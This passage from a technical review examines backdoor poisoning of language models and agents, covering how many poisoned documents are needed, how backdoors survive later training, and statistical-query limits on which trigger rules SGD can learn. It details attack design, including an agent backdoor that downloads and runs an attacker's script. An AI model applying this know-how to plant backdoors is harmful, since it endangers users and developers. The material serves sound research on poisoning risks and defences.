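| Language switch, Pythia-6.9B, same learning rate at all checkpoints | High success after 4 batches | High success after 4 batches | Not tested over a full run |
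| Harmful answers, Llama fine-tuning, constant learning rate | Mostly ineffective | Works with about 100 examples or more | Most effective |
| Harmful answers, Llama fine-tuning, falling learning rate | Mostly ineffective | Ineffective | Most effective |

The team measured the backdoor at different times in Pythia and Llama, which may explain why the results on early poisoning seem to conflict. They tested Pythia right after the poisoned batches, so that result shows that a model can learn the backdoor quickly at any stage of pretraining. They tested Llama at the end of fine-tuning, after clean examples had had time to weaken the backdoor. With the original learning rates, the Pythia result was similar but noisier at the earliest checkpoint.

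When the learning rate falls during fine-tuning, poisoned examples placed at the end fail because the last updates are too small for the model to learn much. This does not explain why, at a constant rate, twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end, even though the backdoor from the early ones had to last through all the clean training that followed. Souly and colleagues suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn. Consistent with this, fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when less clean fine-tuning came before them.

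Concentrating poisoned examples in a few batches is also inefficient. Four Pythia batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than the hundreds that worked elsewhere. In other runs from the halfway checkpoint, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples seen. But the model needed more of them when they made up a large part of each batch. The team suggests that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one update.

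### Why would the count matter more than the share?

Differences in setting could explain why the $\pi\alpha^2$ and $\pi\alpha^4$ laws depend on the poisoned fraction $\pi$ while the results of these experiments depend on the number of poisoned documents. The laws describe a model trained until its average loss over the whole dataset is as low as possible, so adding clean examples gives each poisoned one less weight. In single-pass training, a poisoned document produces an update of roughly the same size whether a million or a billion clean documents surround it. If clean documents do little to undo these updates, the updates accumulate and the outcome depends on how many poisoned documents there are.

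Clean text does little to undo the effects of poisoned examples if it rarely contains anything like the trigger, as with the unused directions in the theorem of Peinemann and colleagues. The Llama experiments were close to this case, because the clean data that grew a hundredfold were harmless requests. The examples that most directly counteracted the poisoned ones were harmful questions without the trigger, answered by refusals, and the team always included equal numbers of the two. It is an open question whether the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant if the number of refusals grew a hundredfold.

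A failed attack on a DNA model shows that strong competition can prevent a model from learning a trigger. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained language models on DNA sequences and tried to make them continue certain short motifs with a fixed, meaningless sequence. In GENERator, an 800-million-weight model that reads DNA in six-letter pieces, two of the three triggers worked, but the third never did, even when 2% of the training data contained it.

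The last piece of the failed trigger was the third most common piece in the whole training corpus. The model was trained on about 27,000 poisoned examples in which the attacker's sequence followed this piece, and 31 million ordinary occurrences in which something else did. This is fewer than one poisoned example per thousand ordinary ones, while the two successful triggers had about four per thousand. The same motif worked in a second model, which processes DNA one letter at a time, so the motif itself was not the obstacle. Three triggers are too few to establish a threshold, and they also differed in length. Still, the case suggests that the share of poison does matter when measured among the examples that contain the same pieces as the trigger. This share can be high for a rare string in a corpus of any size.

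### Dose and response in DNA models

Koilakos and colleagues also measured how success rises with the dose. Instead of training a separate model for each dose, they added poison at an increasing rate during one run and tested checkpoints along the way. For their other model, a 100-million-weight version of Evo 2, the number of poisoned examples seen after a fraction $f$ of the run was $Nf^2$, where $N$ is the total number of poisoned examples. If the run has $T$ examples in all, the model has seen $Tf$ of them by then, so the poisoned share so far is

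$$\frac{Nf^2}{Tf} = \frac{N}{T}f$$

A checkpoint with twice the dose has also trained for twice as long. The design saves a lot of computation, but it cannot separate the effects of count, share and training time.

No trigger worked in either model while the poisoned share was below about 0.35%. Above that, success rose steeply. The success rate for the motif that Evo 2 learned most easily rose from 2% at a share of 0.35% to 14% at 0.42%, passed 80% at about 0.6%, and reached 100% at 0.69%. In both models, a trigger that occurs in none of the corpus's genomes needed the largest poisoned share, so rarity doesn't by itself make a trigger easy to learn, even though it removes competition.

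The threshold share is a hundred times the share of the training data that 250 documents make up for Souly and colleagues' smallest model. The comparison is loose, because the DNA models had to reproduce a long sequence exactly, and the experiment was not designed to find the smallest number of examples that works.

Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a larger Evo 2 model, with about 7 billion weights, for each dose of trigger examples. They trained only a small set of added weights. Every dataset had 50,000 sequences.

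| Poisoned sequences | Success with the exact trigger | Success with natural near-matches |
|---|---|---|
| 516 | 0% | About 0% |
| 860 | 11.8% | About 0% |
| 1,720 | 76.0% | About 0% |
| 3,439 | 91.4% | 5.2% |
| 17,196 | 99.6% | 32.0% |

On sequences without any inserted trigger, the false-positive rate was 0% at every dose. With more poison, the model responded more reliably to the exact trigger, but it also began to react to natural sequences that differed from the trigger by up to five letters (last column). Because the size of the dataset never changed, this experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. It does show that a fine-tuning attack may need well over a thousand examples in one setting and fewer than a hundred in another.

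### A backdoor in an agent

Producing gibberish and switching language are fairly simple behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous one in an agent, a language model whose outputs run as commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's website. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned.

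The later training used clean data and had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to imitate example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, trained it on tasks whose results a program could check.

The poison came in two kinds. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose that stated the link between the trigger and the command. One trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

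| Trigger, model size and kind of poison | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion, declarations | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion, declarations | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion, declarations | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, 4 billion, demonstrations | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
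| Rare string, 4 billion, declarations | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, 4 billion, demonstrations | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Counting one hit in 32 attempts as a success overstates how well the attack works on a single attempt. For the 4-billion-weight model with declarations, the final success rate per attempt was 50.9% for file paths and 1.8% for the rare string. Results also varied between runs, with the middle-sized model's final rate for file paths ranging from 24% to 84%.

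Success was usually low after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format of the test, and rose once fine-tuning taught it that format. Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations work better because the model learns something like a fact from them, which it can apply in new formats, while demonstrations teach a response pattern that later conversations overwrite. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly.

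Because the models all saw the same data, the increase with model size must come from the models. This supports the suspicion that larger models learn more from the same poisoned examples, which may have offset some of the dilution in Souly and colleagues' runs.

False positives were rare. The fully trained agents never produced the command on 300 ordinary requests. When the team removed the rare string from its test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poison never produced it. For file paths, Hu and colleagues report no matching test in which the same requests contain a different company's name. These requests ask for help setting up software, and one published example explicitly asks for a remote setup script, so the high success rate may partly reflect a response to setup requests in general. The success rate was just as high on paths that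 had never appeared in the poison, so the agents had not just memorised a list.

Fewer poisoned documents worked much less well. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes, the final agents never produced the command. These documents were about 200 tokens each, shorter than those of Souly and colleagues. But 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make models produce gibberish, and the final success rate was still at most 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the large one. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and they are too erratic to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour, but they do show that 250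 documents are not always enough.

### Survival through later training

In the agents, DPO and GRPO barely weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors persisted much less. After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. After poisoning at the halfway point, the success rate was close to 100% in every case, but how fast it then fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after early poisoning reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

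Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training. They used German answers as a stand-in for bad behaviour and trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues conclude that their own backdoors did not survive it.

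The two findings are compatible if a backdoor's survival depends on whether later training opposes the target behaviour. Training a model to answer German questions in English directly opposes switching to German. Nothing in the agents' later training taught them to avoid the attacker's command. Souly and colleagues describe results from Zhang and colleagues that fit the same pattern. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived SFT and DPO, while backdoors for answering harmful questions, which safety training opposes, mostly did not. The studies also differ in dose and model size, so this is only a plausible reading of separate experiments.

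### Larger models, complex triggers and harmful behaviour

The largest model in the text pretraining studies had 13 billion weights, and the largest agent tested had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. The trends so far give no reason to expect size to protect these models from backdoors, but nobody has published a test at that scale. Many developers also add a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning to emphasize high-quality data, and its effect on backdoors is unknown.

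The triggers were also simple. Each was a version of rule A: a fixed string or motif, or a file path containing a certain word. None of these pretraining experiments used a trigger that required several phrases together, as in rule B, or a computation on the input, as in rule C. Kaneko's sample counts for rule B come from fine-tuning.

Harmful behaviour is harder to study in pretraining. A model without safety training will often continue a harmful text, so researchers can measure a backdoor for harmful answers only after the developer has trained the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching partly to avoid this problem, and tested harmful answers only in fine-tuning. A poisoned model can also behave differently from the examples it was trained on. Tan and colleagues used poisoned examples that contained only a one-word agreement and no harmful answers.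 The Llama models still went on to give harmful answers, while GPT-3.5-turbo tended to stop after the one word.

The agent study comes closest to testing a harmful backdoor planted in pretraining, but its command was a fixed string that a model can memorise. A coding agent that inserts a different vulnerability into each program would have to adapt to each one, and no experiment has yet measured how many poisoned documents it would take to teach this.

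## Which trigger rules are too hard for gradient-based learning?

The simple triggers in the pretraining experiments show up in averages because the poisoned examples share a feature that correlates with the attacker's label. SGD has trouble learning any rule that gives almost the same batch averages as a different rule would. Parity (rule C) is such a rule when the secret set is large.

### Learning from averages

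Kearns (1998) made this limitation precise in the statistical-query (SQ) model. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) presents the model as a restriction of PAC learning in which the learner has no direct access to examples. The learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns a number within $\tau$ of the function's average over the data distribution, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. For instance, a query could measure how strongly the third bit agrees with the label. Each query may depend on earlier answers, but the learner must succeed whatever errors the oracle makes within the tolerance.

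Gradients are averages of this kind. With the squared loss, the slope for a weight $w_j$ in a network $f$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\right]$$

The first term doesn't involve the labels. The second is the average of the label times a function of the input, which is a statistical query. A gradient step in a network with a billion weights therefore uses the answers to a billion queries at once.

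Training never gets the exact averages. If a quantity has a typical size of 1, its average over a batch of $B$ examples has a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{B}$, so *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning* (Misiakiewicz, 2025) interprets the tolerance as one over the square root of the number of examples. A tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a batch of about a million. Keeping all of a billion averages within 0.001 requires only a few tens of millions of examples, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of averages.

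Gradient training does not exactly match the statistical query (SQ) model. Sampling errors are random, whereas the SQ oracle may return the most misleading answer its tolerance allows. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) that SGD is not strictly an SQ algorithm, because it computes on individual examples.

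### Why parities are invisible to averages

We label triggers +1 and non-triggers −1, and write $\chi_S(x)$ for the label that the parity over the secret set $S$ gives to the string $x$. If $S$ and $T$ are different sets, some position belongs to only one of them, and flipping the bit there reverses one label and leaves the other unchanged. This flip pairs up all the strings, and the two parities agree on exactly one string in each pair. The average of $\chi_S\chi_T$ over uniformly random strings is therefore zero.

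A partly correct guess therefore predicts the labels no better than a completely wrong one. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 7, a learner that guesses 2, 5 and 8 gets half the labels right, the same as a learner that guesses three wrong positions.

Now consider any query. The label has only two values, so the query splits into a part that ignores the label, which the learner can work out from the input distribution alone, and an average of the form $\mathbb{E}[g(x)\chi_S(x)]$ for some function $g$ between −1 and 1. Because the parities are uncorrelated and their squares average 1, they behave like unit vectors at right angles to each other. By Bessel's inequality, the squared projections of $g$ onto such vectors cannot add up to more than the squared length of $g$:

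$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[g(x)\chi_S(x)]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2] \le 1$$

If more than $1/\tau^2$ parities had a correlation with $g$ larger than $\tau$ in size, the sum on the left would exceed 1. For every other secret set, 0 is a valid answer to the query. The oracle can therefore answer 0 every time, and each answer rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. If the learner knows that the set has $k$ of the $n$ positions, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ candidates, and it needs about

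$$\binom{n}{k}\,\tau^2$$

queries to narrow them down to one. Stopping early doesn't help much, because the learner's final hypothesis is itself a function like $g$, and it can have a correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ of the sets that remain.

Blum and co-authors (1994) extended the argument to other classes of rules. In Reyzin's version of their definition, the SQ dimension of a class is the largest number $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations are at most $1/d$ in absolute value. Any SQ learner with tolerance $\tau$ needs at least $(d\tau^2-1)/2$ queries to reach a correlation of even $\tau$ with the target.

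The class of all parities on 100 bits has a statistical query (SQ) dimension of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, although its VC dimension is only 100. Gaussian elimination is not subject to the SQ lower bound because it combines individual examples exactly, but for the same reason it fails when some of the labels are wrong.

### From queries to training steps

For $n=100$ and $k=50$, there are about $10^{29}$ possible secret sets. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of them, so the learner needs about $10^{23}$ queries. In a network with a billion weights, each gradient step amounts to $10^9$ queries, so training would take about $10^{14}$ steps, or about three million years at one step per second.

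We can learn almost nothing about $k=10$ from the same calculation, because the $1.7\times10^{13}$ candidates require 17 million queries and the network makes far more than that in its first step. But the calculation overestimates how much the network learns from those queries, because it treats every slope as a new, well-chosen query. In a real network, many weights respond to similar features, so their slopes carry much the same information.

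Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, found a bound that doesn't depend on counting weights. They fix the weights $w$ and consider how much the whole gradient would change if the secret rule were different. Let $H$ be a set of uncorrelated rules with labels +1 and −1, $F_h(w)$ the average loss when rule $h$ supplies the labels, and $G(w)^2$ a limit on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For a rule $h$ drawn at random from $H$,

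$$\mathbb{E}_h\left\|\nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\right\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|H|}$$

The proof again uses Bessel's inequality. With half the squared loss, the rule affects the loss's derivative with respect to $w_j$ only through $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,\partial f/\partial w_j]$. The squares of these averages sum, over all rules, to at most the average square of $\partial f/\partial w_j$. Their mean over rules is therefore at most that value divided by $|H|$, and summing over the weights gives the bound. The bound also holds for classification losses whose slope is at most 1.

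A bigger network can have a larger $G$, but its sampling noise also grows. The gradient from one example typically has a length of order $G$, so a batch of a million examples gives noise of about $G/1{,}000$. For $k=10$, the part of the gradient that depends on the rule typically has a length of at most $G/4{,}200{,}000$, about 4,000 times shorter than the noise. The table compares the two bounds for 100 bits.

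| Secret positions | Candidate sets | Queries needed at $\tau=0.001$ | Steps needed with a billion weights | Rule-dependent part of the gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | Under 1 | Under 1 | $G/400$ |
| 5 | 75 million | 75 | Under 1 | $G/8{,}700$ |
| 10 | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | 17 million | Under 1 | $G/(4.2\times10^{6})$ |
| 20 | $5.4\times10^{20}$ | $5.4\times10^{14}$ | 540,000 | $G/(2.3\times10^{10})$ |
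| 50 | $10^{29}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{14}$ | $G/(3\times10^{14})$ |

The rule-dependent part of the gradient is small, but it can still add up over many steps. While the weights hardly move, its sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The two become equally long after about $|H|$ examples in total, or 17 trillion for $k=10$. This is a rough estimate, since the noise is spread over many directions and the rule-dependent part might stand out sooner.

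The bound also holds only for weights that are independent of the secret rule. It stops applying once the network has begun to favour the right positions, so by itself it does not prove that SGD fails. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* gives strong evidence for failure, but *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could still reconstruct a parity from gradients on a list of random inputs.

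### Large and small secret sets in experiments

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks to compute the parity of a random subset of $d$ input bits. The networks had one hidden layer of $10d$ units, enough to represent any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew. At around 30 bits, where there are about a billion possible subsets, the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

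Gradient training can learn parities when the secret set is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities over $k = 2$, 3 or 4 positions out of $n = 10$, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples in every batch. For every combination of task and main network type, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly like $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$, which is close to what the SQ bounds predict for small sets.

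In most of these runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Despite this pattern, SGD does not seem to be searching at random, because a random search would occasionally succeed early and Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million trials. Their analysis suggests that the gradient is slightly different at the secret positions from the start and that SGD gradually amplifies the difference. The variance bound allows such a signal because 30 bits and four secret positions give only 27,405 candidates. Gradient training can therefore learn a parity trigger over three or four positions. The computation required rises steeply with the number of secret positions, and on longer inputs Barak and colleagues found that it rose faster than their small tasks had suggested.

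### Comparing rules A, B and C

Suppose half the training examples are triggers, and the network already has a detector for each possible phrase that outputs +1 when the phrase is present and −1 when it is absent. Under rule A, the detector for the trigger phrase always agrees with the label, so their correlation is 1. The number of other phrases matters little, because one gradient step tests all the detectors together.

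Rule B, which requires all of $k$ phrases, gives a weaker signal for each phrase. Take the difficult case in which every non-trigger contains all the phrases except one, chosen at random. A detector for one of the $k$ phrases outputs +1 on every trigger and averages $1-2/k$ on the non-triggers, so its correlation with the label is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{2}{k}\right) = \frac{1}{k}$$

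For ten phrases this correlation is 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance in the parity example. The network can learn to detect each phrase separately, and then it only needs to add up the detectors' outputs and set a threshold. The correlation depends on the attacker's choice of data. If each phrase instead appeared independently in half of all texts, only one text in 1,024 would contain all ten, and the correlation would be 0.002.

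Under rule C, no group of bits smaller than the full secret set has any correlation with the label. A network that has found nine of ten secret positions predicts the label no better than one that has found none, so training cannot build up the rule piece by piece. Adding more examples of the same kind only reduces the noise.

The same difficulty can also arise with continuous inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a theorem by Shamir (2016) about rules that apply a periodic function to a weighted sum of the inputs. For smoothly distributed inputs and the squared loss, the rule-dependent part of the gradient is again exponentially small when the secret weights are large and the inputs have many dimensions. Kaneko's weighted-sum rule, which none of his four language models learned, has the same form, but the theorem doesn't directly cover it because its inputs are whole numbers.

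All these bounds are averages over the possible secrets, so they don't rule out that a given network learns one particular parity easily. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of the parity of all the bits, which a suitable recurrent network can learn. An attacker who can choose the rule could look for one that the network's architecture makes easy to learn.

### When the trigger is rare

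Rarity is a separate obstacle, even for rule A. If triggers make up a share $p$ of the data, the gradient is $1-p$ times the average over ordinary examples plus $p$ times the average over triggers. Changing the triggers' labels affects only the second term, so it changes the answer to a query with values between −1 and 1 by at most $2p$.

Boix-Adserà's *Average-case statistical query algorithms* contrasts parities with the extreme case of rules that each accept a single string of $n$ bits, the trigger. On uniformly random strings, these rules are almost identical, with correlations close to 1, and the class has an SQ dimension of just 1, so it is trivial by that measure. But for $n=100$, the choice of trigger changes the average in any query by less than $10^{-29}$, and a training set of random strings would practically never contain the trigger.

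Poisoning solves this problem by raising $p$. An attacker who inserts the secret string into 1% of the examples can change an average by up to 0.02, which makes rule A easy to learn when it was previously impossible.

A fixed tolerance can exaggerate the difficulty of rare triggers. If a quantity is zero except on a share $p$ of the examples, its average over $B$ examples has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{p/B}$, much less than $1/\sqrt{B}$. Misiakiewicz describes a refined oracle that accounts for this. When $p$ is one in a million, a learner with an error of $1/\sqrt{B}$ would need about a trillion examples to detect the signal. With the smaller error, several million examples are enough, though only a few of them contain the trigger.

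The smaller error applies to weights that ordinary examples don't change, such as the weight of the dark corner pixel in the digit images. The error in these weights depends on how many triggered examples the network was trained on, which is consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

When a parity rule rarely applies, the two obstacles multiply. Suppose rule C applies only to a code after a fixed phrase, and a share $p$ of the examples contain that phrase. The rule-dependent part of the gradient is then at most about $pG/\sqrt{|H|}$. The attacker can raise $p$ almost to 1 by adding examples with the phrase, but this doesn't change the factor $1/\sqrt{|H|}$.

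### The same parity on different inputs

The derivation for parities assumed uniformly random strings, in which each bit is independent and equally likely to be one or zero. A parity that is hard to learn on such strings can be easy to learn on strings drawn from a different distribution. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) stresses that the SQ dimension depends on both the class of rules and the input distribution.

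In the hard case of 50 secret positions out of 100, the gradient can reveal the secret positions one by one if each bit is 1 with a probability of only 1%. Most strings then have at most one 1 among the secret positions. A string is a trigger 69% of the time if a given secret bit is 1, and 31% of the time if it is 0. Bits at other positions make no difference. With bits written as ±1, the average product of the label and a secret bit differs by about 0.015 from what it would be if the two were independent, which is well above the tolerance of 0.001.

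However, the network may not learn the parity from such data. The simpler rule "at least one secret bit is 1" is right on 92% of these strings, but on uniformly random strings it labels almost every string a trigger and is right only half the time. An attacker who trains on easy inputs would still have to make sure the backdoor works on the inputs he plans to use.

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, avoid this by mixing easy and hard inputs. Half of their examples are uniformly random, and in these no single bit correlates with the label. In the other half, the secret bits are all 1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are random. The label is the product of the secret bits, and because their number $k$ is odd, each secret bit in this half equals the label. Over the whole dataset, the correlation with the label is 1/2 for each secret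 bit and 0 for the others.

They prove that a network with one hidden layer can use this signal. The first gradient step gives some of the hidden units nearly equal weights on all the secret positions and almost none elsewhere. Their outputs then depend on the sum of the secret bits, and later steps learn to combine these outputs into the parity. The network must learn the full rule to fit the uniform half of the data. No linear classifier on a fixed set of features can do the same for every secret set unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with $k$.

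The theorem holds for extremely long inputs. Its error bound includes one term proportional to $k^8/\sqrt{q}$ and another proportional to $qk/\sqrt{n}$, where $q$ sets the number of hidden units and $n$ is the input length. If the unstated constants were 1, the bound for $k=3$ would be uninformative unless $q$ were above 43 million and $n$ above $10^{16}$. Daniely and Malach also trained a network of 512 hidden units to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits was even or odd. It reached almost 80% accuracy, while linear models did only slightly better than chance. This supports the contrast with linear models, but it doesn't test whether the network can find a secret set of digits, because all three digits mattered.

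In the example where ones are rare, the inputs are independent of the secret set, so all the information about it is in the labels. In Daniely and Malach's data, the secret bits are also correlated with each other, so anyone could find their positions from the inputs alone.

### Hard rules inside ordinary classes

Parities are artificial, but many familiar classes of rules contain them. Reyzin shows that a decision tree, a nested series of yes-or-no questions, can compute the parity of three bits with seven questions. A finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a limited number of states, can compute a parity over $n$ bits with about $2n$ states. Both classes therefore have a large SQ dimension, which means that some rules in each class are hard to learn, but not that all of them are. A trigger based on a particular grammatical template may still be easy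 to learn, even if an automaton is the natural way to describe it.

Small neural networks are another such class, even when their inputs are real numbers instead of bits. Goel and colleagues consider targets computed by a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, whose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $n$ dimensions. Each target depends on a secret set of $k=\log_2 m$ inputs. Each hidden unit combines these inputs with a different pattern of plus and minus signs, and the network adds the unit's output if the number of minus signs is even and subtracts it if the number is odd. Targets with different secret sets are uncorrelated under this input distribution. With 1,024 hidden units and 100 inputs, there are $1.7\times10^{13}$ such targets, the same as the number of parities over ten of 100 bits.

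They conclude that, within the SQ model, gradient descent with the squared or logistic loss needs more than polynomial time to learn this class, whatever polynomial-size network it trains. The result extends to all SQ algorithms if the labels are +1 or −1, drawn at random with probabilities that the target sets. Independently, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) strengthened the bound for gradient descent from $n^{\Omega(\log m)}$ to one that grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

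These results apply to the hardest targets in the class. Other researchers have proved that gradient descent can learn networks with one hidden layer when the units' weight vectors point in sufficiently different directions or when all the output weights are positive. In the hard construction, the units all use the same few inputs and half of the output weights are negative, so the units' contributions largely cancel.

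## What can training not learn if it sees each example only once?

The statistical query (SQ) bounds don't settle whether SGD can learn a parity trigger in a single pass, because SGD computes its gradients from individual examples. The answer depends on how much detail from each example reaches the weights.

### Batch size and rounding

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that the answer depends on how finely the computer rounds the gradient. In their model, every slope lies between −1 and 1. The computer averages it over a fresh batch of $b$ examples and rounds the result to a multiple of $\rho$. They prove two results:

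- If $b\rho < 1/8$, SGD on a suitable network can match any algorithm that learns from individual examples, including Gaussian elimination.
- If $b\rho^2 > C\log(Tp/\delta)$, SGD on any network can do no more than an SQ algorithm with tolerance $\rho/8$. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $p$ the number of weights, $\delta$ a small allowance for extra error and $C$ an unspecified constant.

In a batch of $b$ examples, one example shifts the average by about $1/b$, which is detectable if the rounding is finer than that. If the rounding is much coarser than the sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{b}$, the batch average looks the same as the average over the whole distribution, so the effect of an individual example can't be detected.

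For a batch of 32, the first condition requires $\rho$ to be below 1/256. This takes nine binary digits of precision, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic easily provides. A batch of a million needs 23 digits, close to the limit of that arithmetic. The second condition is much harder to meet. With $\rho$ = 1/256, a billion weights, 100,000 steps and $\delta$ = 0.01, the batch would have to exceed 2.4 million times $C$. Ordinary training therefore often falls outside the range where the SQ bounds provably apply.

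The proof of the first result uses a procedure that recovers a whole example from batch averages. It counts how many examples in a batch begin with a given string of bits, starting with the empty string. The count is exact because an average of zeros and ones over $b$ examples is a multiple of $1/b$. If several examples match, the procedure adds a 0 or a 1 to the string, with probabilities proportional to how many of the matching examples have each bit next, and continues with a fresh batch. If none match, it tries another batch. If exactly one matches, the procedure gets its remaining bits from other averages over the same batch, since no other example contributes to them. Gaussian elimination needs about 110 examples to learn a parity on 100 bits, and 1.1 million batches are enough to recover them with at most a 10% chance of failure.

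However, the network in this proof is very different from an ordinary one. It contains the entire learning algorithm as a circuit and uses its weights to store intermediate results. Its units have a response curve with a flat middle section, which keeps rounding errors from altering the stored values. An attacker who could install such a network could more easily write the trigger rule into the weights. An attacker who controls only the training data depends on how SGD behaves on the networks that developers actually use.

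### A lower bound for plain SGD

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove bounds for SGD without using the statistical query (SQ) model. They analyse plain SGD with one fresh example per step. The network can have many layers, but the first must take weighted sums of the $d$ inputs. The target depends on the inputs only through a few secret directions. For example, a parity over four bits depends on only four inputs.

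Suppose the first layer has a single unit with weight vector $w$. Each example $x_t$ changes $w$ by a multiple of $x_t$, so after $T$ steps

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t x_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum. If the $a_t$ were fixed numbers and the inputs Gaussian, $w$ would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. The cosine of its angle to a secret direction would typically be about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs. In real training, $a_t$ depends on the label, and this dependence can pull $w$ towards the secret direction. The pull is weak as long as the cosine is small.

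Let $\psi(r)$ be an upper limit on the length of the average gradient when the cosine is $r$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Barzilai and Shamir prove that the cosine stays near $1/\sqrt{d}$ for about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\psi(1/\sqrt{d})^2}$$

steps. The square arises because the noise again adds up only with the square root of the number of steps.

The theorem requires inputs with mean zero, no extreme values and nearly constant length. Gaussian inputs and uniformly random bits meet these conditions. The starting weights must be random, and the learning rate can be at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Rare examples must also not dominate the updates. Barzilai and Shamir measure how much they do with a gradient condition number $\kappa$, which compares the largest possible squared slope with the average squared slope. The bound is weaker when $\kappa$ is large.

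This last condition matters for poisoning because $\kappa$ would be about 10,000 if only one example in 10,000 produced a sizeable slope. That could happen late in training, when the model already predicts ordinary text well but still predicts the poisoned examples poorly. The theorem therefore applies better to a training set in which every example follows the secret rule than to a large corpus with a small fraction of poisoned examples.

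Barzilai and Shamir apply the theorem to two kinds of target, both with Gaussian inputs. One is the sine of a secret weighted sum whose weight vector has length $\sqrt{d}$. This is a continuous analogue of parity, because on strings of bits a suitable sine of the sum of the secret bits gives the parity. For networks with one hidden layer, the loss stays almost exactly at its starting value for at least $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps, even if the hidden units also compute sines and so match the form of the target. The guarantee is weak for short inputs. If the theorem already holds at these values of $d$, it covers only about 22,000 steps at $d$ = 1,000 but about 2.3 billion at $d$ = 10,000.

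The other target is a product of $k$ smooth functions with mean zero, each depending on a different secret direction. Here $\psi(r)$ shrinks like $r^{k-1}$, so SGD needs at least about $d^{k-1}$ steps. Replacing the smooth functions with signs would turn the product into a parity, but the jump in the sign function violates the theorem's smoothness condition. The general theorem allows random bits as inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir don't work out the bound for an exact parity of those bits.

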